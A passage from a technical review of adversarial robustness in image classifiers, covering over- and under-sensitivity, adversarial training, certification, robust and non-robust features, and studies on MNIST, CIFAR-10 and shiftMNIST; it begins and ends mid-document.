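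However, a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255 per pixel value allows an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.7. Attacks on standard networks nearly always succeed within that bound, so the ellipsoids explain why a region gets closer as dimensions are added, but not why it gets so close.

Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks and found that those with lower participation ratios had higher robust accuracy and regions farther from other images. Even the most robust networks had ratios far above those of photographs. The correlation is real, but its meaning is uncertain. Random noise varies about equally in all directions, so samples that start from noise and move only a short way will have a high ratio whatever the network has learned. Samples must move farther before a robust network becomes confident, and this alone could lower the ratio.

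The comparison with photographs also sets every image a network accepts as a cat against only the pictures that cameras have taken, not every image people would accept. People still recognize a cat in a photograph with faint noise added, so the set of images they accept also extends in all 3,072 directions. That set may well be much smaller than the network's region, but the number of directions doesn't measure how much smaller.

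### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed a more specific explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). Photographs lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In their account, training first brings the decision boundary close to this surface almost everywhere. It then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that each training image falls just on the correct side. The shortest way across the boundary leads straight off the surface, which would explain why adversarial perturbations are so small and look like noise. Their main experimental evidence is that the perturbations are roughly perpendicular to their estimate of the surface.

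That evidence is weaker than it seems, because in a high-dimensional space almost every direction is roughly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. If the surface has 20 dimensions in a space of 3,072, a random perturbation has only about √(20/3,072), or 8%, of its length along the surface. The angle supports the account only if adversarial perturbations are closer to perpendicular than random ones, or if perturbations confined to the surface have to be much larger than rival accounts predict. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary also lies close to the data, so closeness alone doesn't distinguish the two accounts. The dimpled manifold account is distinctive in its claim about the order of events in training.

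The picture was meant to explain over-sensitivity, but it would also help explain the results of Level Set Traversal. If the "goose" region runs just off the surface of natural images, next to photographs of every other class, then a path from a goose to a terrier can stay in the region by keeping slightly to one side of that surface. The small step against the gradient would push the path to that side. Without it, the path would drift back into the "terrier" region, which is consistent with the runs without step 5 falling short. Balasubramanian and colleagues did not estimate where the surface lies, so their experiments do not test this explanation.

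## Training against small perturbations and its effect on under-sensitivity

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence against over-sensitivity. Ordinary training lowers a network's average loss on the training images as they are, whereas adversarial training lowers it on the most damaging version of each image that an attacker can make within the bound. If θ stands for the weights and S for the set of allowed changes, the goal is

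min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where E is the average over the labelled training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with PGD, the multi-step gradient attack. Each training iteration has three steps:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current weights.
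3. Change the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the labels of the originals.

The attack has to start again in every iteration, because changes that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a bound of 8/255, so an iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. It also uses TRADES, a common variant of the loss that combines the ordinary loss on the unaltered image with a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the altered and unaltered copies.

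In both versions, the network learns to give x + δ the same label as x for every allowed δ, regardless of the oracle's label for x + δ. So if an allowed change turns a 3 into a 5, training pushes the network to label the 5 as a 3.

### Certification

Because PGD can miss the worst change, some researchers instead use certification, which means proving that no change within the bound can alter a network's label. For a linear score, the formula for the worst-case change, ε times the sum of the absolute weights, provides such a proof. The two-feature model has a score of 0.3 at (1, 0.2), and its weights sum to 1.1, so its label there cannot change if each coordinate changes by less than 0.3/1.1, or about 0.27.

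One common method for certifying a deep network passes ranges through its layers. Each pixel starts with a range of ±ε around its value, and the method computes lower and upper bounds on the value of every unit. If the lower bound on the true class's logit is above the upper bound on every other class's logit, no allowed change can alter the label. The ranges are usually wider than necessary because the worst cases for different units may never occur together, so certification can fail even when no adversarial example exists. Researchers reduce this problem by including the ranges in the training loss, so that the network learns weights that keep them narrow.

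A certificate guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same within a region, but the oracle's label can still change there. At the point (0.1, 2), the two-feature model's score is 2.01, so its label is certified for changes of up to about 1.8 per coordinate. The oracle's label flips as soon as x₁ falls by more than 0.1. The model is therefore provably wrong on almost half of the certified square around this point, where the oracle assigns the other class.

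### Current robust accuracy and its cost

The top CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench, Bunzel's comparison from July 2026, classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. Amini and colleagues made it by adding MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the activations, to a network that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained.

The figure of 75.28% is too high. RobustBench, the leaderboard from which Bunzel took it, also lists a "best known" robust accuracy of 73.10% for the same model. The lower figure comes from an attack that replaces the gradient of the added operation with a usable approximation, so at least part of the apparent gain was gradient masking. The original network, without MeanSparse, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy and now ranks first. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse's score likewise fell from 44.78% to 42.25%,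 slightly below the 42.66% of the network it modified. Bunzel notes that the newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so it may be missing better ones.

With a robust accuracy of about 74%, the best network on the list still misclassifies roughly one test photograph in four. It gets about 6% wrong without any attack, and AutoAttack causes it to misclassify another 20%.

Robust training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared each defended model with published results for undefended ones. The last column of the table includes only the models for which he found an undefended result with exactly the same architecture.

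| Data and bound | Defended models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average clean accuracy lost, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points (30 models) |

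The gaps to the best undefended network of any kind are larger, from 7.7 to 29.5 points, but they also reflect differences in architecture and training data. Even the matched comparison isn't controlled, because the undefended results come from other teams that used other training methods. The gap is smaller for the ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, 5.85 points below the best undefended network.

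One plausible reason for this drawback is that a network that responds less to all changes also responds less to real differences between classes. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, found a small-scale version of this in the last layer. A layer that measures the distance from an image's activations to a stored centre for each class resisted attacks better than the usual weighted sums but was worse at telling classes apart.

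### Why no single bound removes both faults

Clean accuracy doesn't show whether robust training has made a network under-sensitive, because test sets contain few images that have almost turned into another class. Tramèr and colleagues approached the problem from the definition of the bound. For an image x with label y, they define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives it a different valid label:

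ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor garbage }.

In the two-feature model, where the oracle looks only at the sign of x₁, ε*(x) is just the absolute value of x₁.

They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input with the same label as x is closer to x than any input with a different label. The usual norms are not aligned. Moving a 3 a few pixels to the side changes many pixel values greatly, while turning it into a 5 can require changing only 20 pixels. So for some image x, an image b of another class lies at distance ε*(x), while an image a of the same class lies further away. Suppose a network keeps its label everywhere within ε of x.

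- If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the bound doesn't reach a. The network may still get a wrong, which makes it over-sensitive to the harmless difference between x and a.
- If ε is larger than ε*(x), the bound includes b. The network then gives b the label of x, so b is an invariance-based adversarial example.

An error is possible when the bound is small and certain when it is large, so robustness within a norm bound can't rule out both over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity, whatever the bound. This doesn't prove that every reduction in one fault must increase the other, because a perfect classifier would pass the robustness test at any ε below the smallest ε*(x).

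Researchers also use one ε for a whole data set, although ε*(x) varies. In the two-feature model, it is 1 at the point (1, 0.2) but 0.1 at (0.1, 2), so a bound of 0.5 is safe at the first point but too large at the second. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) found that some pairs of digit classes are easier to turn into each other than others. Their paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, is an earlier version of the study by Tramèr and colleagues.

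A better distance would help, but a perfectly aligned one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Someone who had such a distance for digits could keep one labelled example of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest example. By the definition of alignment, the nearest example would always be from the image's own class, so ten labelled images would be enough to solve digit recognition. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images with the same label and 1 otherwise. An imperfect distance could still be useful if it is wrong less often than the usual norms.

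Testing only for over-sensitivity can miss a classifier's errors entirely. The 2019 paper demonstrates this with the concentric spheres and a classifier that ignores ten of 500 coordinates. An attacker who starts on the outer sphere can shrink the coordinates the classifier uses and enlarge the ones it ignores, which changes the classifier's label while keeping the point on the outer sphere. This doesn't work from the inner sphere, so a test for over-sensitivity there would find nothing, even though that is where the classifier is under-sensitive.

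### Digits that change within the bound

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST because it was the only image data set on which networks could withstand large perturbations. Their attack doesn't depend on any network, so they could show people one set of images and then test every network on it. The attack starts with a test digit, such as an 8, and rotates all training digits of other classes by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, and slants and resizes them. It then picks the version closest to the 8.

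The next step depends on the norm. For the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many pixels change by any amount, the program groups the pixels that differ strongly into regions and tries copying each combination of regions into the 8. A generative network trained to produce digits scores how closely each result resembles the new class. This step halved the number of changed pixels, and the successful images differed from the originals in 25.9 pixels on average. For the ℓ∞ norm, the program moves every pixel towards the chosen digit as far as the bound of 0.3 or 0.4 allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the bound.

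The panel of 40 people gave a new label to 55% of the ℓ0 images, 21% of the ℓ∞ images at 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. The handmade images did so 26% of the time at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4, so the automated attack finds far fewer class changes than the larger bound allows. (The breakdown for the ℓ0 images adds up to 107 out of 100. The 2019 version has 48 successes in its text and 55% in its table, so 55 may include images on which fewer than 70% of the answers agreed.)

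The next table shows how often each network gave the same label as people on the automated images whose label had changed. A dagger marks attacks that go beyond the bound or norm the defence was designed for.

| Network | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ℓ0 defence (sparse Fourier transform) | 38% | 19%† | 27%† |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
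| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56%† | 0% | 16%† |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 2 | 27%† | 5%† | 19%† |

ABS (analysis by synthesis) classifies a digit by how well a separate generative model of each class can reproduce it. Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white. The 2019 paper explains why this step makes the model both robust and under-sensitive. Almost all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of less than 0.5 rarely moves one across the threshold, and the step removes small perturbations. But it also removes a stroke drawn on the black background at a brightness of 0.4. People can see that added strokes have turned a 1 into a 4, while the network receives the same black-and-white image as before. Binary-ABS had a robust accuracy of 60% on ordinary sensitivity tests at a perturbation size of 0.4.

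Every defended network did worse than the undefended one, but the samples are small. At 0.3, only 21 images changed their label, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images. The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 version, a different one matched people on only 54% of the ℓ0 images and none of the ℓ∞ images. Compared with that network, ABS and the network trained with an ℓ∞ bound were slightly better on the ℓ0 images, and no defended network was worse on the ℓ∞ images. The evidence that defended networks fail is therefore stronger than the evidence that they differ from undefended ones.

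The clearest failure is a certified network by Zhang and colleagues. They proved that it gives at least 87% of the test digits their original label, which they count as correct, under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On all 100 automated images at 0.4, including those that had not changed class, it gave the original label 96% of the time and matched people's labels 63% of the time according to the paper's results section, or 60% according to its introduction. On the 50 handmade images, it matched people's labels only 12% of the time.

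These numbers are close to what a network would score if it never changed its answer. People gave a new label to 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so the old label was still right for 63% and 12%, respectively. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same even on images whose true label has changed.

### Were the bounds simply too large?

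One could object that bounds of 0.3 and 0.4 are too large for MNIST. If a person can turn 88% of digits into other digits within the bound, nobody should train a network to ignore such changes, and a smaller bound might avoid the problem.

Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with ℓ∞ bounds from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger bounds agreed less often with people's labels for the altered digits. Even networks that withstood only changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than undefended ones did. A second series, trained with another norm and tested on the ℓ0 images, showed the same pattern.

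The extra invariance also extended beyond the training bound, but the robustness did not. A network trained with a bound of 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy against PGD at 0.3, yet it was more likely to miss a real change of class at 0.3 and above than an undefended network was.

The argument about ε*(x) doesn't predict this. At a small enough bound, no training image receives a wrong label, which removes the errors that were certain to occur, and a network could in principle resist small changes while noticing larger ones. Other errors remained, so the result suggests that adversarial training also changes which features the network relies on. This answers the objection for the networks tested, but they all had the same small architecture, and the ℓ∞ test still used only a few dozen digits.

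### Photographs and the human ceiling

A change with a small norm can alter the class of a photograph too. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same ℓ2 norm to the original, and the noise was invisible. A network whose output stayed the same under every change of that size would give the pineapple and the goldfinch the same label. They also cite work by Sharif and colleagues in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. But the usual bound on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues expected the trade-off between over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity to become visible on photographs only once networks for them were much more robust.

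Bartoldson and colleagues found signs of a problem at 8/255. Their project began as a study of how far larger networks and more data can improve robustness. Over hundreds of training runs, they fitted the loss with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. (The full version also accounts for the quality of artificially generated training images.) As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The fitted E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching even that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available at the time.

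To find out why the curve levels off, the researchers examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, classified the attacked versions. Human accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the 2,629 were invalid.

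If people had classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for networks. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4. Excluding the invalid images raises the estimate for people to 96.46% and the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

For 39% of the invalid images (about 280), most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The attack had apparently turned one animal or vehicle into another. The rest showed no clear object, so the oracle would give many of them its garbage label.

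None of these 2,629 images shows under-sensitivity, because the network had either changed its answer or been wrong from the start. On the 280 or so deceptive images, it gave the same label as people, which the benchmark counted as an error. These deceptive images show that the standard bound is already larger than ε*(x) for some photographs. To reach a robust accuracy of 100%, a network would have to keep the old label on them, which would make it under-sensitive. Whether current networks are under-sensitive within 8/255 depends on whether people would also keep their label on the 7,371 images where the network kept its own. The human ceiling is based on the assumption that they would, but nobody checked.

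The ceiling is also a rough estimate. All three people belonged to the research team, and they made some mistakes on the unaltered images too. The close match between 90.46% and the fitted limit could be partly luck, since one number comes from three people and the other from a long extrapolation. In preliminary checks, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used during training can also produce invalid images, which adversarial training then pairs with labels that no longer fit.

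### Augmentation and training against both faults

A network can learn to ignore real changes of class only if its training images of different classes are far enough apart. MNIST digits are all centred and upright, so digits of different classes are usually far apart, and a network can keep the same label over a large distance around each one. Adding shifted and rotated copies to the training set brings different classes closer together. If a shifted 3 lies very near a 5, no network can label both correctly and also keep each label over a large distance.

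Tramèr and colleagues therefore combined adversarial training with data augmentation, which adds altered copies whose label is known to stay the same. For each digit they tried ten random combinations of shift and rotation, ran 40 steps of PGD on each, and trained on the most damaging result. As expected, high robust accuracy became harder to reach at large bounds. The networks agreed with people more often on digits that had changed class, but those trained with large bounds still did worse than an undefended network. Augmentation also requires knowing in advance which changes preserve the label, which is easy for a shifted digit but harder for the many ways photographs of one object can differ.

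A more direct remedy is to train on invariance-based examples with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues did this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). They made 500 images with the automated attack, asked ten people to label them and used the most common answer as the label. They tested the networks on 100 PGD examples with a perturbation limit of 0.3 and on 100 handmade images from Tramèr and colleagues.

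| Training | Accuracy on unaltered digits | On sensitivity-based examples | On invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance-based | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Rauter and colleagues also found that adversarial training made a network worse at noticing changes of class. Training it on invariance-based examples afterwards recovered some of the loss but undid much of the robustness. Mixing sensitivity-based and invariance-based examples in every iteration gave the best compromise. Human labels were essential. When the team used labels assigned by the algorithm instead, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 17.4% on sensitivity-based examples and 28.0% on invariance-based ones.

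No network in the study did better on invariance-based examples than the one with ordinary training. The mixed training therefore limited the damage from adversarial training but did not fix the original weakness. The results also fluctuated during training, and at one point the mixed network reached 87% and 76%. Choosing that moment by its test score would exaggerate how well the method works. (A score of 57.9% is also impossible on exactly 100 images, so the description of the test may be incomplete.)

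*Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022) describes a different approach, which adds a loss term that pulls together the activations of images from the same class and pushes apart those of different classes. This reportedly improved accuracy on invariance-based examples without reducing it much on sensitivity-based ones. But the baseline comparison used FGSM, a one-step attack that many networks withstand even though stronger attacks defeat them.

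### Robust features and invariant decisions

Other experiments suggest that adversarial training makes networks less invariant. People recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks more often than those of ordinary ones. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found a similar improvement when they altered one photograph so that its hidden activations matched those of another.

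They altered a photograph so that its activations in the last hidden layer matched those of a target photograph, at first without limiting the change. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the altered photograph kept its own appearance, as in the earlier feature-matching experiments, but with an adversarially trained one it came to look like the target. That network gave the same result when they started from noise, and when the target came from a class absent from its training data. This finding concerns the layer just before the logits, although Tramèr and colleagues describe it as one about the logits themselves.

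When researchers limited how far the image could move, they could match the ordinary network's activations with a small change. For the adversarially trained network, they couldn't come close until the limit was much larger than the bound used in training. Training therefore affected the network well beyond the small region around each image that the training attacks had explored.

These results don't conflict with the digit experiments, because a network can keep information in its hidden layers without using it in its decision. If the two-feature model had a hidden layer that stored both x₁ and x₂, that layer would keep every point distinct, but the model would still give (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.2) the same label. An adversarially trained network could likewise represent the change from a 3 to a 5 in its hidden layers and still label the image "3".

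The size of the change also matters. Engstrom and colleagues let the image change as much as needed to match the target, and the search for metamers has no limit either. Tramèr and colleagues considered only bounded changes, for which adversarial training explicitly rewards a constant label. A network whose activations barely respond to small changes will tend to do well on the unlimited tests, because only a large change can make its activations match those of another image. It will tend to do badly on the bounded test whenever a small change alters the true class. The high confidence of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 across triangles of images is also consistent with more invariant decisions, although the transformer in that comparison showed the opposite.

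This explanation is consistent with all the results, but none of these studies ran both kinds of test on the same network. Engstrom and colleagues used photographs and small ℓ2 bounds, while the failures on changed digits come from MNIST, mostly with much larger bounds. An experiment could separate the effect of the layer from the effects of the data and the bound by showing people photographs that change class within a small bound and testing the same networks for matching activations.

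## Why ordinary training produces both failures

The two-feature model makes no mistakes on data in which x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign, so training on such data does not favor the oracle's rule. Most explanations of the two failures start from this kind of redundancy, but they differ on whether a network learns the wrong rule because of the data, the loss, the way networks learn or the limited width of their layers.

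### Features that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, blame the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

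It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst allowed change δ to every image:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose the training data for the two-feature model are the points (1, 0.2), labelled plus, and (−1, −0.2), labelled minus, in equal numbers. After scaling, both coordinates have a usefulness of 1. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.3, the usefulness of x₁ can fall to 0.7, so x₁ is robust. The scaling multiplies x₂ by 5, so its usefulness can fall to 1 − 5 · 0.3 = −0.5, which makes x₂ useful but not robust.

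Ordinary training lowers the loss on unaltered images, so a network will use a helpful pattern that is invisible to people as readily as it uses ears or a tail. An attacker can then flip the network's answer by changing that pattern. Networks trained on similar data should find similar patterns, which would also explain why attacks transfer between them.

The best-known evidence is an experiment on CIFAR-10 that has four steps:

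1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Make a small adversarial perturbation that leads an ordinary network to label the image "cat".
3. Put the altered image into a new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on this set alone and test it on unaltered test images with their normal labels.

To people, the whole new training set looks mislabelled, but the new network still learned to classify ordinary photographs. A companion post, also called *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 44%, compared with 10% for guessing. Only the perturbation linked the images to the correct meaning of their labels, so it must have contained patterns that real cats also have.

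In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the data. For each training image x, they took an unrelated image, changed it until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of x, and gave it x's label. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness on the normal test set, although the training included no adversarial examples.

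As a control, they matched the activations of an ordinary network instead. The resulting images mostly kept the appearance of the unrelated starting images, as in the earlier feature-matching experiments, so their labels looked wrong. A network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. The images that expose an ordinary network's under-sensitivity therefore still contain patterns that predict the label, though not ones that people would use.

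### Replies to the mislabelled experiment

Three months after the paper appeared, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected comments and new experiments from several groups.

One worry was that a perturbation towards "cat" might also make the visible parts of the image very slightly more catlike, so the new network could have learned from faint traces of ordinary features. *Robust Feature Leakage* shows that such leakage is possible. Ilyas and colleagues answered that one version of their data set controls for it by giving every class a fixed target label. For example, all dogs are labelled "cat" and all cats "bird". A network that relied on visible features would then call real dogs cats. Andrew Ilyas reported in a forum thread that the network's answers matched the true labels more often than the shifted ones.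 Fragile features therefore had more influence than visible ones when the two pointed to different classes.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned what the result proves. He trained a network on a completely mislabelled set of unaltered images, and the network still generalised to the normal test set. He treats the original experiment as a special case of learning from a model's errors. If a network classifies a particular dog as a cat, the error contains information about the features that network associates with cats, and a second network can learn from many such errors. The original experiment therefore shows that the perturbations contain information about the classes, but it is weaker evidence that this information consists of a special kind of pattern that only networks use.

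Some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn the original task. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs". It also repeats the mislabelled experiment and again finds good accuracy on the normal test set. Fragile features are thus one source of over-sensitivity, and Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes in a footnote.

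The account explains less about under-sensitivity. In its simple form, it holds that a classifier uses every useful feature, including the visible ones, so the classifier's output should change when a dog turns into a cat. The output stays the same only if the fragile features outweigh the visible ones, as they did in the version with fixed targets.

### Features that are too robust

Tramèr and colleagues argue that under-sensitivity comes from the opposite kind of feature, one that predicts the label in a data set but stays the same when the true class changes. Their example from MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This number is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, but presumably has very little to do with whether a digit is an 8 in handwriting generally. It probably works in MNIST because the digits are centred, straightened and almost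 purely black and white, which removes much of the variation that would otherwise hide the difference in ink between 8s and other digits.

They describe the effect of such cleaning with an artificial task. The class z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 2 numbers:

- x₁ = z/2. The oracle uses only the sign of x₁.
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
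- x₃, …, x_{d+2} are independent normal variables with mean z/√d and variance k.

The constant k sets how much the inputs vary. At k = 100, x₂ agrees with the class only 50.5% of the time, and the sign of the sum of the last d numbers agrees about 54% of the time. Cleaning removes unusual inputs, which lowers k to 1 + α for some small α. If α = 0.01, these figures rise to 99.5% and 84%. Both features now predict the label well, although the oracle still ignores them.

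It is easy to write down a classifier that is accurate but fragile on the cleaned data. Take the score

6·x₁ + (x₃ + … + x_{d+2})/√d,

which averages 4 for the plus class and −4 for the minus class, with a standard deviation of about 1. Its sign is almost always right. Lowering every coordinate by 8/√d takes 8 off the second term, so the average for the plus class falls below −4 and almost every answer is wrong. With d = 10,000, this is a change of 0.08 per coordinate, while the true label changes only when x₁ moves by 0.5.

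A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ has the opposite fault. It is right about 99.5% of the time, and it looks extremely robust because x₂ is always +1 or −1, so no change of up to 0.99 per coordinate can alter its answer. But an attacker can change the true label without changing the classifier's answer by moving x₁ slightly more than 0.5, so there is always an input within a bound of 0.99 that the classifier gets wrong.

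The model shows that both kinds of classifier exist, but not that training would find them. Tramèr and colleagues claim that the most accurate classifier on the cleaned data is fragile, but in the task as they specify it, no classifier is more accurate than the sign of x₁, which withstands every change below 0.5. They add a few random labelling errors to prevent this, but random errors don't make any other feature more informative. They also mention making x₁ hard for a given type of network to learn. That would work, and it is more realistic, since the shape of a digit is harder to compute than its amount of ink.

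Adversarial training with a large bound favours overly robust features more directly. Within a bound of 0.99, an attacker can flip x₁, so the oracle's feature is non-robust by the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, and training discourages its use, leaving only x₂. The certified network of Zhang and colleagues shows that this can happen on real data. It can happen only if training images of different classes are far enough apart, as they seem to be in MNIST, and if the resulting rule also works on new images.

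Ordinary training does not favor x₂ in this way, but it does not discourage its use either. The account therefore allows under-sensitivity in ordinary networks and predicts more of it in networks trained with large bounds, which is consistent with the results on digits. Together with the explanation based on fragile features, it covers both over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity.

### What cross-entropy leaves out

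Jacobsen and colleagues trace under-sensitivity to the loss. Their argument uses mutual information, I(y; z), which measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y. If the ten digits are equally common, the label contains log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, so nothing can provide more than that about it.

An invertible network keeps everything in the image x and divides it between the logits z_s and the nuisance variables z_n. The total information about the label can therefore be split in two ways:

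I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s),

or, starting from the nuisance variables instead of the logits,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n).

The vertical bar means "given", so I(y; z_n | z_s) is the information about the class that the nuisance variables add once the logits are known. Cross-entropy training raises I(y; z_s). Once the logits contain all 3.3 bits, training can barely reduce the loss further, whatever z_n contains. If z_n also contains all 3.3 bits, the second way of splitting the total gives I(y; z_s | z_n) = 0. The nuisance variables then contain everything the logits reveal about the class, and the network's answer may depend on only one of several copies of that information.

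The remedy that Jacobsen and colleagues propose is to drive I(y; z_n) down. Their independence cross-entropy loss adds a second network, the nuisance classifier, which tries to predict the label from z_n. If θ stands for the weights of the main network and φ for those of the nuisance classifier, the goal is

min_θ max_φ E[ −log p_θ(y | z_s) + log q_φ(y | z_n) ],

where p_θ and q_φ are the probabilities that the two networks give the correct label. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is high when the nuisance classifier succeeds, so the main network lowers it by removing class information from z_n. Since the network is invertible, that information can't disappear. (In practice they add a further term that pushes the nuisance variables towards independent normal distributions.)

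They also prove a theorem about what happens when someone replaces the training images with altered ones. It has three assumptions:

- Training has succeeded completely, so that I(y; z_n) = 0 on the original images.
- The alteration does not make the nuisance variables more informative about the label.
- On the altered images, knowing z_n never makes the logits more informative than they are alone. This excludes codes in which neither part reveals the class but the two together do.

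The logits then contain all the information about the label that the altered images contain. The theorem as printed equates it with the information in the original images, but the proof establishes only this weaker statement. The network can still give wrong answers without losing any information, for example by labeling every 3 as a 5 and every 5 as a 3.

The first assumption also fails in Jacobsen and colleagues' own experiment. On MNIST, a classifier that saw only the nuisance variables, which were supposed to contain no class information, had an error of 0.34% after ordinary training and 27.7% after training with the new loss. Guessing would give an error of 90%. Fano's inequality, a standard bound in information theory, implies that a classifier with an error of 27.7% has access to at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits of class information, or about half, although Jacobsen and colleagues describe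 the new loss as removing most of it.

The new loss nonetheless had a visible effect, though it barely changed ordinary test error (0.38% instead of 0.39%). When the researchers held the logits fixed and moved the nuisance variables towards those of another digit, the image changed in style but kept its class. After ordinary training, the same procedure had turned the image into the other digit. The evidence for this difference is limited because it consists of printed samples.

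### Shortcuts in shiftMNIST

Shortcut learning means learning a rule that works on the training data but isn't the one people intended. Jacobsen and colleagues built a data set, shiftMNIST, in which a network can learn such a rule. In one version, each training digit has a single extra pixel near the left edge, and its position reveals the class. The test digits don't have this pixel. In the other version, each class of training digit has its own type of background texture, and the test set pairs digits and textures at random.

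All the networks learned the training data almost perfectly, with errors of at most 0.53%. Their errors on the altered test sets were far higher.

| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The paper reports improvements of about 38 (39 by its own figures) and 28 percentage points, but these compare the invertible network with a ResNet, so they combine the effects of the loss and the architecture. With the architecture held fixed, the new loss lowered the error by about 22 and 14 points. Changing only the architecture lowered it by 17 and 14. Both therefore matter, but the lowest error was still 35%, on digits that a conventional network would classify almost perfectly.

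Jacobsen and colleagues interpret these errors as excessive invariance to the shape of the digit. By definition, removing the pixel tests for over-sensitivity, because it changes the network's answer but not the true label. A direct test for under-sensitivity would keep the pixel and replace the 3 beside it with a 5. Relying only on the pixel would make a network fail both tests. The trained networks did not rely on it entirely, since the invertible one still got 43% of the digits right without it.

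The information argument explains why a network may ignore the digit once a pixel identifies the class, but not why the network learns to use the pixel rather than the digit, or why the features it uses are often so easy to flip.

### Directions the training data do not need

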